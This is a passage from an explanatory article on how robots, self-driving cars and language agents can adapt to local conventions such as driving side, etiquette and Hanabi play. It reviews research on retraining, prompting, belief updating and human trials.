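| Collided | 1.2 | 0.4 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| Did both | 2.7 | 0.3 | 8.1 | 1.1 |
| Only ran out of time | 20.5 | 6.5 | 33.3 | 9.7 |
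| All failures | 57.7 | 7.7 | 63.3 | 13.6 |

In Singapore, 35 of the 50 points that NOMAD gained came from cars no longer leaving the road. The paper describes the same trend in the other direction, but the gain in Boston was split more evenly, with about half coming from staying on the road and nearly as much from finishing in time.

The table probably understates collisions, because a simulated car carries on after hitting something, and the journey counts as a success if the car still reaches its goal. An owner choosing a version of the program should therefore also look at its total collision rate.

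In one Boston scene, four cars started in right-hand traffic under the control of the Singapore clone, which had learned to drive on the left. One drifted left into the oncoming lane and hit another head-on after 3.6 seconds, and a third drifted left off the road. By the end, three of the four had collided and none had reached its goal. With NOMAD, all four kept right and arrived safely.

This differs from the passing game, in which two agents that both keep left pass each other smoothly. The cars in Boston also shared a habit, since the same program controlled all of them, but they started in lanes laid out for the opposite habit and had to cross paths to follow their own. The crash therefore shows a mismatch between the cars' habit and the road layout, not between the cars and local drivers.

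When the other cars replayed recorded human journeys, NOMAD reached its goal less often, though still far more often than the clone. The researchers suggest that it had learned to rely on others giving way in return. The recorded cars couldn't give way to it, as in Cornelisse and colleagues' test.

The third car in the Boston scene left the road because of a habit. To separate the effect of driving side from that of road geometry, the researchers mirrored the Singapore map, which put its traffic on the side the Boston clone had learned to drive on. The clone's success rate rose only from 42.3% to 44.0%, and mirroring the Boston map for the Singapore clone raised its rate from 36.7% to 38.2%. The driving side therefore explains a small part of the loss, and narrower lanes and different junctions probably explain more. NOMAD also brought similar gains between Boston and Pittsburgh, where everyone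 drives on the right.

NOMAD was able to change a convention because the map already contained the new one. Every lane has a direction, and each car starts facing that way with its goal further along. A car that keeps to its old side meets oncoming traffic and loses reward.

Other habits don't show on a map. The researchers acknowledge that lane maps don't capture local driving culture, and their realism score doesn't directly measure horn use, signals or courtesy gestures. The penalty may even preserve foreign habits. If Boston drivers accept smaller gaps than Singapore drivers, and those gaps cause no collisions in the simulator, the training doesn't discourage them and the penalty favours keeping them.

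### Retraining a pedestrian for drivers who yield

Designers can put some of these missing habits into the simulator by hand. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (Wang, Ebel and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated pedestrian built this way for testing automated cars. It can stop, walk, run or step back, and it judges the distance of nearby cars imperfectly. It gains 40 points for crossing the road and loses 120 if a car hits it, with smaller penalties for delay, near misses and effort.

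The researchers first trained the pedestrian among cars that didn't yield to it. They then trained it further in lighter, slower traffic where drivers gave way much more readily. Afterwards, it hesitated less before stepping out, turned back less often and crossed in stages less often. It also walked more, and ran and stepped back less.

Traffic density, speed and yielding all changed together, so the experiment doesn't show how much of this came from yielding. Density could explain some of it, because in the original traffic the odds that the pedestrian would hesitate rose nearly twelvefold with each step from low to medium to high density.

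Wang and colleagues also chose the new settings themselves and didn't compare the retrained pedestrian with people from a place where drivers behave that way. An owner using the method for a particular city would need to know how often its drivers yield. One figure from a published traffic study might be enough, rather than a library of recordings.

### Correcting a plan with the local traffic code

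A traffic code includes rules that a lane map may leave out, such as whether drivers may turn right at a red light. *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents LLaDA, an early system that applies such rules without retraining.

Suppose a car's plan is to turn right at a red light in New York City, and another driver honks. The LLaDA system gives the language model GPT-4 the plan and a description of what happened, and GPT-4 picks one or two keywords. LLaDA then finds the paragraphs of the local driver's handbook that contain those keywords, and GPT-4 uses them to revise the plan. It cancels the turn because New York City forbids turning right on red unless a sign permits it. With San Francisco's rules, it keeps the turn but adds that the car must first stop completely and yield to pedestrians.

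The measured benefit of LLaDA's corrections was tiny. Li and colleagues trained a route planner on Singapore driving and tested it on recorded Boston scenes, comparing its plans for the next three seconds with what human drivers did. The corrections reduced the average error from 0.63 to 0.62 metres and the collision rate from 0.58% to 0.56%. Few three-second stretches are likely to depend on a rule that differs between the two cities, so this test could easily miss a real benefit.

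Twenty-four people also judged its advice in eight situations. They said the advice strictly followed the relevant law in 70.3% of their judgements and was very or extremely useful in 82.8%. Some of them evidently found advice useful without being sure it was legal.

GPT-4 was too slow to correct a moving car's plans continuously, and LLaDA depended on accurate descriptions of the scene. Faster models and better descriptions would ease both problems, but they would not supply rules missing from the handbook. Written sources can also easily contain mistakes. One caption in the paper itself says that people drive on the right in Singapore and on the left in California, although the advice pictured above it correctly tells the driver to keep left in Singapore.

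### Naming a culture in a prompt

The owner of a language agent can add written information to its prompt. This can be as short as the name of a country, or it can be a longer description of what people there do. Most studies of such prompts measure advice or survey answers, which are only a rough guide to how an agent would behave when dealing with people.

*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of prompt in 9,261 situations from 75 countries. The norms come from the online guide Cultural Atlas. In one situation, a guest in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present, and the model has to say what the host should do. According to the guide, people there don't open gifts immediately. Two other language models judged whether each answer fitted the documented norm, and the table gives the percentage that did.

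| What the prompt added | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.7 | 40.4 | 51.9 |
| The country | 58.2 | 63.2 | 74.5 |
| The norm, without the country | 76.0 | 77.4 | 82.4 |
| The country and the norm | 92.6 | 93.1 | 95.5 |
| The country and a false norm | 17.6 | 16.2 | 42.9 |

Naming the country in the prompt raised scores, and stating the norm as well raised them much more. The highest scores are less impressive because those prompts contained the norm the judges were checking for. They still show that a model can apply a rule it has just read, which is what an owner with a reliable guide needs.

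All three models did worse with a false norm in the prompt than with no information at all. In many cases, they followed the false norm even though they had answered correctly when given only the country's name.

When the prompt attributed the false norm to a guide to local customs, only 5% to 7.5% of the advice was right, compared with 43% to 91% when the user expressed doubt about the norm. An owner who loads an etiquette guide into an agent presents its mistakes in the most persuasive way, so someone from the receiving group should check the guide first.

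Arif and colleagues reduced the problem by training the models on examples in which the right answer corrected a false norm. When the prompt contained a false norm, the share of good advice rose to between 85% and 93%, even for countries left out of the training. When the prompt contained a true norm, the share fell by about 5 to 7 percentage points. The researchers warn that a model trained this way may also contradict someone who accurately describes their own community's customs.

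Asking a model to think about local norms without telling it what they are is less dependable. In *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions*, Liu, Reichart and Korhonen (2026) had six small models talk to a simulated person from one of five countries, a task closer to conduct than giving advice is. A judge scored each conversation from −1 for breaking a norm to 1 for following the norms. Telling the models to reason at every turn about the situation and the norms that might apply clearly helped only one model, whose average score rose from −0.17 to −0.04. Another model's average fell from −0.06 to −0.13.

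### When a prompt produces a stereotype

Prompts that name a country usually move a model's stated values towards that country's, but unevenly. In *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025), such prompts brought seven of eight models closer overall to the values of six countries, but did worse than expected for France. The effect also depends on the language of the prompt. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) reports that naming a country reduced the models' total distance from American and Chinese values by 18.7% in English but only 4.9% in Simplified Chinese. For a specific ritual, naming the country may have almost no effect. It hardly changed how the larger models handled taarof in English.

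The greater danger is that a model will exaggerate the differences between groups. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, had four models answer surveys as if they were people from different countries. When the prompt said only that the person was born and lived in a certain country, the differences between countries were 184% to 501% of those among real people. With detailed personas that included invented jobs, beliefs and lifestyles, the differences were only 14% to 59% of the real ones. The program generated those details without using the country, which may be why the personas were so alike across countries.

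*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tested how well four leading models of the time, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, could estimate how people in 90 societies would rate 150 everyday situations. Although the prompts named each society, the models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their real size. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter, with an average correlation between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect match.

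The two studies used different models and gave them different tasks, which may explain the contrast. Eriksson and colleagues asked for a society's average rating, while Chae and colleagues asked a model to play one person at a time. If a model gives the same typical answer for nearly every Kenyan it plays, the results leave out the variety among real Kenyans and make Kenya look more different from other countries than it is.

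An agent that plays a member of a group may also caricature how that group talks. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), the words that most distinguished the models' portrayals of Asian women included "petite", "golden" and "delicate". How much the models stereotyped depended on how the prompt indicated the person's group.

A persona can also raise a score without adding any knowledge of the culture. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) tested models on the culture of the Igbo, a people of south-eastern Nigeria. Llama 3.1 8B scored 8.1 to 12.8 points higher when it answered in a persona, and a professor persona helped most. The paper suggests that personas simply prompted the model to answer more carefully. Personas changed the strongest models' scores by at most 0.8 points.

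Describing the practice is therefore safer than assigning the agent a nationality. An instruction such as "If a host in Iran declines payment, offer again before accepting" specifies what the agent should do, whereas "You are Iranian" makes its behaviour depend on whatever the model associates with Iranians.

### Choosing between a map, a rulebook and recordings

The right source depends on how fully someone has written the convention down. Any good lane map shows which side of the road to drive on, and a car can practise with it in a simulator. The traffic code covers whether a car may turn right on red, so a rulebook is the better source for that. Neither is likely to include the gap that drivers actually leave when they merge. To learn that, an owner needs to watch local drivers, and the half hour of recordings that Cornelisse and colleagues used may help a lot.

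Manners are often only partly written down. An etiquette guide can explain that an Iranian guest should refuse food at first, but it is less likely to describe how a host recognises a sincere refusal. Owners could state the general rule in the prompt and spend their recording time on the cases it doesn't settle.

Agents should be most careful with habits that people seldom write about. Eriksson and colleagues found that models judged cultural differences best for kissing and flirting, and poorly for talking and reading a newspaper. They suggest that people discuss vulgar behaviour more explicitly in text, which gives models more to learn from. If that is right, asking a language model about local customs will work worst for the ordinary habits that an agent encounters all day.

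The corridor robot's owners have a hospital floor plan, but it has no lanes or arrows. If they used NOMAD on it, keeping left and keeping right would earn the same reward, and the penalty for departing from the old policy would favour keeping right. Even after a billion steps of practice on an accurate plan, the robot would still keep right in Singapore. Before training, its owners would have to find out which side people there use and mark it on the plan as a direction of travel.

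## Adapting during the encounter

If the corridor robot's owners can't find out which side people keep to, the robot can still learn this while operating, because everyone who walks past provides some evidence. The robot stores a probability that people there keep to the right, updates it after each encounter and picks its own side accordingly.

### How fast a belief can change

Suppose the robot from a keep-right country starts 90% sure that the new group also keeps right. It assumes that members follow their group's convention 90% of the time, whether that is keeping right or left. Then the first person passes on the left.

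In a keep-right group, 10% of people would pass on the left, and in a keep-left group, 90% would. Multiplying the starting probability of each kind of group by these figures gives 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for keep-right and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for keep-left. The two are now equally likely, so the robot's belief that the group keeps right has fallen to 50%. If a second person passes on the left, it falls to 10%.

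Each person who passes on the left cuts the robot's odds that the group keeps right to a ninth of what they were. A robot that starts 99% sure (odds of 99 to 1) falls to 92% after the first person, 55% after the second, and about 12% after the third. A robot that starts 100% sure never changes its side, however many people it blocks.

In the passing game, where waiting scores 0.6, the robot should wait whenever its belief is between 12.5% and 87.5%. The robot that started at 90% keeps right for the first person, waits for the second, and keeps left after that. It learns while it waits because the person has to choose a side to get past. The robot that started at 99% keeps right for two people before it waits, so its extra confidence leads to one more clash.

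The speed of learning also depends on how consistent the robot assumes people are. If it assumed that they follow their convention only 60% of the time, each person who passed on the left would divide the odds by only 1.5. Starting from 90%, the robot would have to see six people pass on the left before its belief fell below 50%.

### One person's habit and a group's convention

The calculation treats every passing as independent evidence, which is wrong if the same people keep coming back. Suppose that each person always takes the same side, and that 90% of people take their group's side. When a nurse passes on the left, the robot's belief that the group keeps right falls from 90% to 50%. If she passes on the left four more times, it stays at 50%, because she would do that in either kind of group. If four other people had passed on the left instead, the robot would be almost certain that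 the group keeps left. The nurse's repeated passings still show which side she takes, so the robot should keep left for her and wait when it meets a stranger.

Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021), in *From partners to populations*, built a model of human communication on this distinction. The model has two levels. Θ stands for the conventions of a community, and φₖ for the way partner *k* uses words. After observing partner *k*'s behaviour *D*ₖ, a speaker updates both:

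*P*(φₖ, Θ | *D*ₖ) ∝ *P*(*D*ₖ | φₖ) × *P*(φₖ | Θ) × *P*(Θ).

The right-hand side multiplies how well a set of habits φₖ explains what the partner did, how common those habits would be in a given community Θ, and how plausible that community was to begin with. One partner's behaviour is strong evidence about φₖ but weak evidence about Θ, since the partner may be unusual. When several partners behave alike, the community becomes the better explanation, and the speaker expects the next stranger to behave the same way.

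The researchers tested this with 92 people in 23 groups of four. Participants described abstract shapes over text chat so that a partner could pick out the right one. In games like this, a description such as "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" soon shrinks to "martini". Participants switched partners every 16 rounds until they had played with all three other members of their group.

Descriptions got shorter as people worked with each partner and longer again when a new partner arrived. If people had held the same expectations for everybody, they would have kept using the short names. Their opening descriptions also got shorter from one partner to the next, so they weren't starting from scratch each time. Practice at describing shapes could explain some of that shortening, but not why members of a group increasingly used the same words while different groups settled on different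 ones.

The model also gives old observations less weight, in case a partner changes. In one simulation, each observation counts 80% as much as the next one. An agent that forgets at this rate could follow a group through a change of convention, but it could never draw on more than the equivalent of five observations at full weight.

Hawkins, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Respect the code*, added a level for groups smaller than the whole population, such as a profession or a team. They predicted that speakers would expect a new convention to hold within a group but not outside it. They put 132 people into groups of four, each with a team colour, and had them play a similar game. Participants then described the shapes for a future member of their own team and for a member of the other team.

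Participants' descriptions averaged 8.0 words for their own team and 8.9 for the other team. The difference is in the predicted direction but small, perhaps because the teams were only colours on a screen. Even the descriptions for their own team were longer than the 7.3 words participants had used when they started with their third partner. Other people identified the shapes slightly better from the descriptions written for the other team, but only when the writer had done those first.

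A hospital robot could sensibly keep separate estimates of which side staff and visitors will pass on. If ten nurses have passed on the left, an eleventh probably will too, but a visitor may have learned a different habit elsewhere. The robot would need a reliable way to tell the two groups apart, such as a uniform.

People also extend conventions to new situations. In *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (2025), partners who had agreed on names for some pictures also described new pictures more similarly than before, though the effect faded as the new pictures became less like the named ones. By analogy, the side of a corridor a person walks on is probably a good guide to which side they take on the stairs, but a poorer guide to where they stand in a lift.

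### Separating the rules from the convention

An agent that has to relearn the whole task for every new partner will adapt slowly. Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, therefore split an agent's neural network into a task module, which learns what the task requires whoever the partner is, and a separate module for each partner, which learns that partner's conventions. The agent multiplies the probabilities that the task module and the current partner's module give to each action, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

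Suppose the corridor robot can go left, go right or drive straight at the person. Its task module gives these options probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and its module for a keep-left partner gives them 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The products are 0.4, 0.05 and 0, so the robot goes left 0.4/0.45, or 89%, of the time. For a new partner, it starts with a blank partner module but keeps the task module, so it still avoids driving straight at anyone.

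This design doesn't force the rules into one module and the conventions into the other, so Shih and colleagues added a penalty that pushes the task module towards the average of the agent's best responses to all its training partners. How well this separates rules from conventions depends on how varied those partners are. If half of them keep left and half keep right, the average is an even split, and the partner modules have to determine which side to take. But if they all keep right, the average is "go right", and the task module learns a local convention as if it were a rule.

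Shih and colleagues first checked that people carry conventions from one task to another. They had 23 pairs try to choose the same option without talking, then gave them a changed version of the task. When two options were equally good, pairs coordinated much better on the first try if they had faced the same two options in the earlier task.

The modular agent adapted to new partners better than three alternatives, including a single network shared by all partners. The tests were a choice game like the one people played, a block-placing game and a small version of Hanabi. Nearly all the partners were programs, although one test used partners built from the recorded choices of the 46 participants. The method assumes that a partner's choice in one situation doesn't help predict their choices in others. That assumption is wrong for people who extend names to similar pictures, so the agent would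 miss useful clues.

### Probing, leading and following

All these agents try to work out what a partner does and then fit in, which misses an opportunity if the partner could also do something better. The workshop version of *ConventionPlay* compares the situation to two strangers who each speak several languages and try a few to find the best one they share. An agent that always follows would stick with whichever language the other person spoke first.

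*ConventionPlay* trains an agent in three steps. It first produces partners that each follow one fixed convention, and groups them by convention using their cross-play scores. It then trains a set of adaptable partners, each with fixed partners from only some of the conventions, so one might be able to follow conventions A and C, and another B, C and D. Finally, it trains the agent with both kinds of partner. The agent can't tell at the start which kind it has met, so it learns to try a valuable convention, see whether the partner follows, and switch to the partner's convention if it doesn't.

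The researchers tested the agent in three games. In the matching game, two players have 20 rounds to choose the same action out of eight. In the meeting game, they have to go to the same landmark out of six. In the manufacturing game, they build an object by one of five methods, such as welding or riveting, and lose time whenever they change tools. Each game had a version in which all conventions gave the same reward and one in which each gave a different reward.

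The table compares *ConventionPlay* with the best of seven rival methods, including fictitious co-play, in each test. Scores are percentages of the highest possible score with the same partners. The scripted partners can also adapt, but they follow rules the researchers wrote by hand.

| Game | Partners | Different payoffs: *ConventionPlay* | Different payoffs: best rival | Equal payoffs: *ConventionPlay* | Equal payoffs: best rival |
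|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Fixed | 86.0 | 95.3 | 94.4 | 95.6 |
| | Adaptable, trained | 81.1 | 64.2 | 86.8 | 73.1 |
| | Adaptable, scripted | 51.0 | 49.1 | 93.7 | 94.8 |
| Meeting | Fixed | 96.7 | 88.4 | 91.7 | 98.2 |
| | Adaptable, trained | 91.3 | 74.8 | 98.0 | 99.1 |
| | Adaptable, scripted | 77.7 | 62.9 | 89.0 | 93.9 |
| Manufacturing | Fixed | 62.9 | 60.7 | 84.5 | 91.5 |
| | Adaptable, trained | 67.4 | 18.2 | 86.1 | 85.4 |
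| | Adaptable, scripted | 68.1 | 28.5 | 75.2 | 81.6 |

When payoffs differed and partners could adapt, *ConventionPlay* clearly beat its rivals in five of six tests and matched the best of them in the sixth. When all conventions had equal payoffs, it usually matched the best rival or fell a little behind, because it had no better convention to lead a partner towards. A robot passing people in a corridor would gain little from this method, since both sides are equally good. The method would suit a team that hunts hare out of habit but could get a higher payoff by hunting stag.

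Probing takes time, which is wasted on a partner who can't adapt. When the partner in the matching game stuck to the worst convention, *ConventionPlay* took three to six rounds to adopt it, while most rivals did so within three. This delay explains why *ConventionPlay* did worse than the best rival in that game when partners couldn't adapt.

All the partners were programs. The scripted partner in the matching game copied the agent as soon as the agent took an action the partner could follow. A person might think the same move was a mistake, or understand it and still not want to change.

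### When both parties adapt

Several rivals did very badly in the manufacturing game because each player waited for the other to commit to a method. People who meet in a corridor more often have the opposite problem. Both commit at once and step the same way, then both correct themselves and block each other again.

*Oscillations in two-person avoidance control* (Kish, 2016) models how two fast walkers who suddenly notice each other dodge back and forth. This happens only if both first swerve towards the same side of the corridor and their reactions lag enough for each correction to come at the wrong moment. It ends as soon as one of them stops or says something.

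More adaptation can make the robot and the person less likely to get past each other. Suppose that after a clash the robot switches sides with probability *r* and the person with probability *h*. They get past each other if exactly one of them switches, which has probability *r*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *r*). If both always switch, they never pass. If each tosses a coin, each try succeeds half the time, so they need two tries on average. If the person switches 70% of the time, a robot that always switches gets past on 30% of tries, compared with 70% for a robot that never switches.

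In *How do walkers avoid a mobile robot crossing their way?* (2016), walkers who were on course to cross first changed their path and let the robot go ahead in 29% of cases. A robot that reverses its choice at every sign of trouble can therefore undo a person's attempt to let it pass.

*Proactive Opinion-Driven Robot Navigation around Human Movers* (2022) describes a robot that quickly commits to passing on one side, even without evidence about which is better. The paper proves that this breaks deadlock. In its experiments, a robot biased towards one side still got past people reliably when they chose the conflicting side. But it passed closer to people who did nothing to help, so a robot that commits still needs enough room to avoid someone who is looking at a phone.

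Robots can also get stuck when each does too much to avoid the other. *NH-TTC* (2019) explains that if two robots each take full responsibility for avoiding a collision, both swerve, find the way clear, turn back towards their goals and are on a collision course again. The usual remedy is for each robot to make part of the detour. This works when both follow the same rule, but a robot can't count on an unfamiliar agent to make the rest of the detour.

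The same thing can happen with words. Hawkins and colleagues point out that after a misunderstanding, the listener learns what the speaker meant and the speaker learns how the listener interpreted the words. If both then adopt the other's meaning, they have swapped meanings and will misunderstand each other again.

This is a nuisance for walkers, but Johnson (2019) warns in *The Colliding Reciprocal Dance Problem* that it can end in a fatal collision for vehicles, which can't stop or turn instantly.

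### When there is no room for a trial

The agent in *ConventionPlay* could safely probe because a wrong guess lost it one round out of 20. A self-driving car can't safely test which side of the road people drive on, because a wrong guess could cause a crash. In conversation, a probe may be safe but rude. An agent that offers a guest food five times to test whether their refusal is sincere will get its answer but annoy the guest.

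If a clash in the corridor scores −5 instead of −1, the robot should wait even if it knows the local convention perfectly, because keeping to the side that 90% of people use averages only 0.4, less than the 0.6 for waiting. Where collisions are serious, the robot should slow down or wait whichever side it believes people use.

Many encounters also happen only once. If the robot starts 90% sure of the wrong side, it will probably clash with the first person it meets, and what it learns can only help people who come later. A visitor who comes to the hospital for one appointment may never benefit. The owners can avoid much of this by parking the robot against a wall for an hour to watch people pass one another. If several robots work in the building, they should share what they learn, or each will repeat the same early mistakes.

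### Waiting, signalling and asking

A robot that waits for people has to make clear that it is waiting for them. *Walking with Robots* (Brown, Pelikan and Broth, 2026) analyses six hours of video of cleaning robots in a large European airport and discusses the "halting problem", in which a robot stops suddenly and the people around it stop too, unsure whether to go or let it pass. Self-driving cars have caused similar stand-offs by appearing to yield and then moving off just as the other driver did. A robot that is going to wait should therefore slow down early, pull over to one wall and stay there until the person has gone by.

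Signalling early which side one will pass on keeps both parties moving. In the first of two hallway studies in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, 45 people walked back and forth along a two-metre-wide corridor and repeatedly met a robot head-on. One version of the robot steered early towards a side chosen at random. Two others adapted their side to where the person seemed to be heading. A fourth emphasised its destination at the end of the corridor, and a fifth gave no signal.

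People walked more smoothly, with fewer abrupt changes of speed, when the robot signalled a side than when it gave no signal. Even the random version had this effect, though it must have signalled the less usual side about half the time. An early signal may partly offset the harm of a mismatched convention, because the person can see where the gap will be. However, people rated the adaptive versions as more competent, at 5.7 and 5.8 on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.1 for both the random version and the one without signals. The version that emphasised its destination, which people already knew was the other end of the corridor, was rated lowest, at 4.6.

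In the second study, the robot's signals still helped distracted people walk smoothly, though their ratings didn't consistently improve. The robot moved at only a third of a metre per second, so people had plenty of time to read its path. A faster robot would have to signal from further away.

A language agent can lower the risk of misleading a listener by saying more. In one of Hawkins and colleagues' simulations, a speaker is 55% sure that each of two words means the right object to the listener. Using one word misleads the listener 45% of the time, while using both does so only if both mean the wrong object, which happens about 20% of the time. If the words conflict, the listener learns nothing but isn't misled. The speaker can drop the extra word once the listener has understood it a few times.

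An agent can also ask, and the answer is usually better evidence than a guess from behaviour. But questions follow conventions too. If the traveller's agent in Tehran asked the taxi driver whether he really meant to refuse payment, it would raise something both sides normally leave unsaid. It would do better to ask the traveller, who can tell it to insist on paying. The agent should then remember the answer as advice about taxi drivers in Iran, not about everyone who turns down money.

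## Testing with the people who will meet the agent

Whichever remedy the owners choose, they will probably test it on simulated partners first, because these cost less than human testers and are always available. A program that imitates the receiving group can expose some clashes, but it usually won't learn to work around the agent as a person would. The owners also can't ask it whether it would like to work with the agent again.

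### Simulated partners and real ones

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) compared agents trained with copies of themselves to an agent trained with a model of human players in the game Overcooked. They recorded pairs of people playing together, split the recordings in two, and trained a behavioural clone, a model that imitates the players, on each half. The new agent trained with one clone, and the other stood in for people in the tests. The self-play agents scored far lower with the stand-in than with their own copies. The agent that had trained with a clone did much better with the stand-in than the self-play agents did.

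The researchers then paired each of 60 people with one of three agents. One agent had trained by self-play, one in a population of agents, and one with the clone. The clone-trained agent scored higher than the other two in three of the five kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. The ranking was similar to the one in simulation, but the differences were smaller.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned the agents' habits and worked around them, which the stand-in couldn't do. In the ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents kept moving in one direction and colliding with people until the people gave way. Testing with the stand-in therefore exaggerated how much soup a team would lose, but counting soup in tests with real people didn't show how much of the adjusting the people did.

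Tests between programs can also miss what people read into a partner's actions. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, found that the convention gap (the predicted failure rate minus the actual one) was large among human Hanabi players but almost vanished in pairs of rule-based programs, at −0.6 percentage points. In older games between people and three other programs, people played cards that had a 38% to 41% chance of failing, going by the hints' literal content. Their actual failure rate ranged from 14.4% with a program that reasoned about intentions when choosing hints to 34.4% with one that didn't. People took similar risks with every program, but the hints from the last one supported those risks much less.

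### When players dislike a partner that scores well

Hu and colleagues tested Other-Play with board game players but compared only scores. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) also asked people what they thought of their partners. Each of 29 adults played three games with an Other-Play agent and three with SmartBot, a program that has hand-written rules and uses common human conventions. The participants didn't know which agent was which, and the researchers balanced the order in which they played with the two.

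Scores with SmartBot and Other-Play didn't differ significantly, although 29 people are too few to show that the agents were equally good. But the players clearly preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, and felt that they and it understood each other better. One player scored 70 points in total with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot, but still strongly preferred SmartBot.

The 19 players who considered themselves experienced rated Other-Play lower than the 10 novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. A clash of conventions would produce this pattern, since experienced players have more conventions to clash with. Siu and colleagues similarly suggest that experts decide by recognising familiar situations, and that an unpredictable partner disrupts this. A trial with only beginners could have missed most of the problem.

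The question about mental effort was the only one on which players had no clear preference. Their comments suggest that Other-Play sometimes took little effort because they had given up on working with it, so owners can't rely on a low effort rating as a sign of smooth cooperation.

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), a follow-up with 241 people, found that team scores predicted people's preferences only weakly to moderately. Scores and preferences do sometimes agree. In Zhang and colleagues' Overcooked trial, the combined agent scored highest, and people also found it less frustrating and less obstructive than the other agents. An owner can't know in advance whether the two will agree, so a trial should measure both.

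### The Hanabi challenge

Trials with people are expensive and hard to repeat exactly. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* therefore gives every developer the same simulated players. Its organisers trained models to imitate people in 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games of Hanabi, then improved the models through self-play with a penalty for straying from human play. They keep these models private so that nobody can train against them. Developers can train their own agents on 3,079 released games. They must register their test in advance, and they get one run of 1,000 games with the simulated players.

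The table gives average scores out of 25 from the results published in June 2025.

| Agent | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, after repeated rounds | 21.04 | – |
| Trained with a clone of human players | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious co-play | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Clone improved by self-play | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 | 6.34 |
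| DeepSeek-R1, told the players' conventions | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| Behavioural clone | 2.12 | 3.31 |

The best two-player agent had used no human games. The behavioural clone predicted people's next moves better than any other entrant but was the worst partner, so an agent that imitates recordings accurately can still fail as a teammate. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from January 2025, played only 100 games, and its scores are a historical baseline. Describing the conventions in its prompt raised its two-player score from 5.43 to 9.91 but hardly changed its three-player score.

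The organisers had not yet tested their simulated people in games with real people. In two-player games, the simulated players' most likely move matched the recorded person's move 63% of the time. All the games came from one website, whose players use a shared set of strategies called the H-Group conventions. A high score is therefore much stronger evidence that an agent suits this community than that it would suit a club with other habits.

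The released games also have unusually high scores. The release excludes every game that scored below 13, and the remaining games average about 23.4 points, compared with 18.5 in the sample Fukushima and Puphal took from the same website. A developer who trains on them sees little of what people do when a game goes badly.

### Crossing agents with groups

None of these trials compared two groups of people with different conventions. To find out whether a mismatch causes trouble, owners need to test one agent trained on group A and another trained on group B, each with participants from both groups. The greeting experiment in Egypt and Japan used this design, though with scripted robots.

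Suppose that two such trials produce these scores out of 100.

| Agent | Trial 1: people from A | Trial 1: people from B | Trial 2: people from A | Trial 2: people from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on A | 80 | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| Trained on B | 62 | 78 | 70 | 50 |

An owner who tested only the agent trained on A would see the same fall from 80 to 60 in both trials and might blame its foreign conventions each time. The other agent's scores show whether that is right. If *S*(*a*, *g*) is the average score of the agent trained on group *a* with participants from group *g*, the value of matching the agent to the group is

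½ [*S*(A, A) + *S*(B, B) − *S*(A, B) − *S*(B, A)].

In trial 1, matched pairs average 79 and mismatched pairs 61, an 18-point advantage for matching. In trial 2, both average 65, so matching gives no advantage. Both agents in trial 2 score 20 points lower with people from B, even the agent trained on B, so the drop is due to the participants or the setting. The people from B may have had less practice or a narrower corridor. Switching to the agent trained on B would lower the score with them from 60 to 50.

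The formula cancels out differences in the agents' skill and in how easy the groups are, because a more skilful agent gains points with both groups and an easier group adds points for both agents. These differences may not cancel near the top of the scale. If the task is so easy that everybody scores almost 100, even a serious mismatch will hardly show, so the owners should make the task harder before the main trial.

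The trial also needs enough people. If each participant meets one agent and each of the four combinations has *n* participants, the standard error of the matching value is σ/√*n*, where σ is the standard deviation of individual scores. If σ is 30 and each combination has 25 people, the standard error is 6 points. A measured value of 18 would then have a 95% interval of about 6 to 30, which is enough to show that matching helps, but not precisely how much.

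Having every participant meet both agents reduces the number of people needed, because each person serves as their own comparison. But someone who has just learned one agent's habits may expect them from the other, so half the participants should start with each agent, and the owners should also analyse the first meetings separately.

### What to record

A team's score doesn't show who adapted. Suppose a robot and a person get in each other's way 100 times without a collision. If the person gives way 95 times, the robot has a problem that a count of successful passes would miss. The table suggests what to record for a corridor robot and for an agent that talks.

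| Measure | In a corridor | In conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Joint success | Both arrive without undue delay | The user gets what they wanted |
| Near misses | Sudden stops, and passes closer than a set distance | Mistaken actions that the user catches in time |
| Who gives way | How often the person stops or changes sides | How often the user has to repair a misunderstanding |
| Interruptions | How often people break off a task or a chat to let the robot by | How often the agent talks over the user |
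| Comfort | A short rating after each meeting | A short rating after each conversation |
| Willingness to continue | Whether people choose the robot's route again | Whether users keep the agent when offered another |

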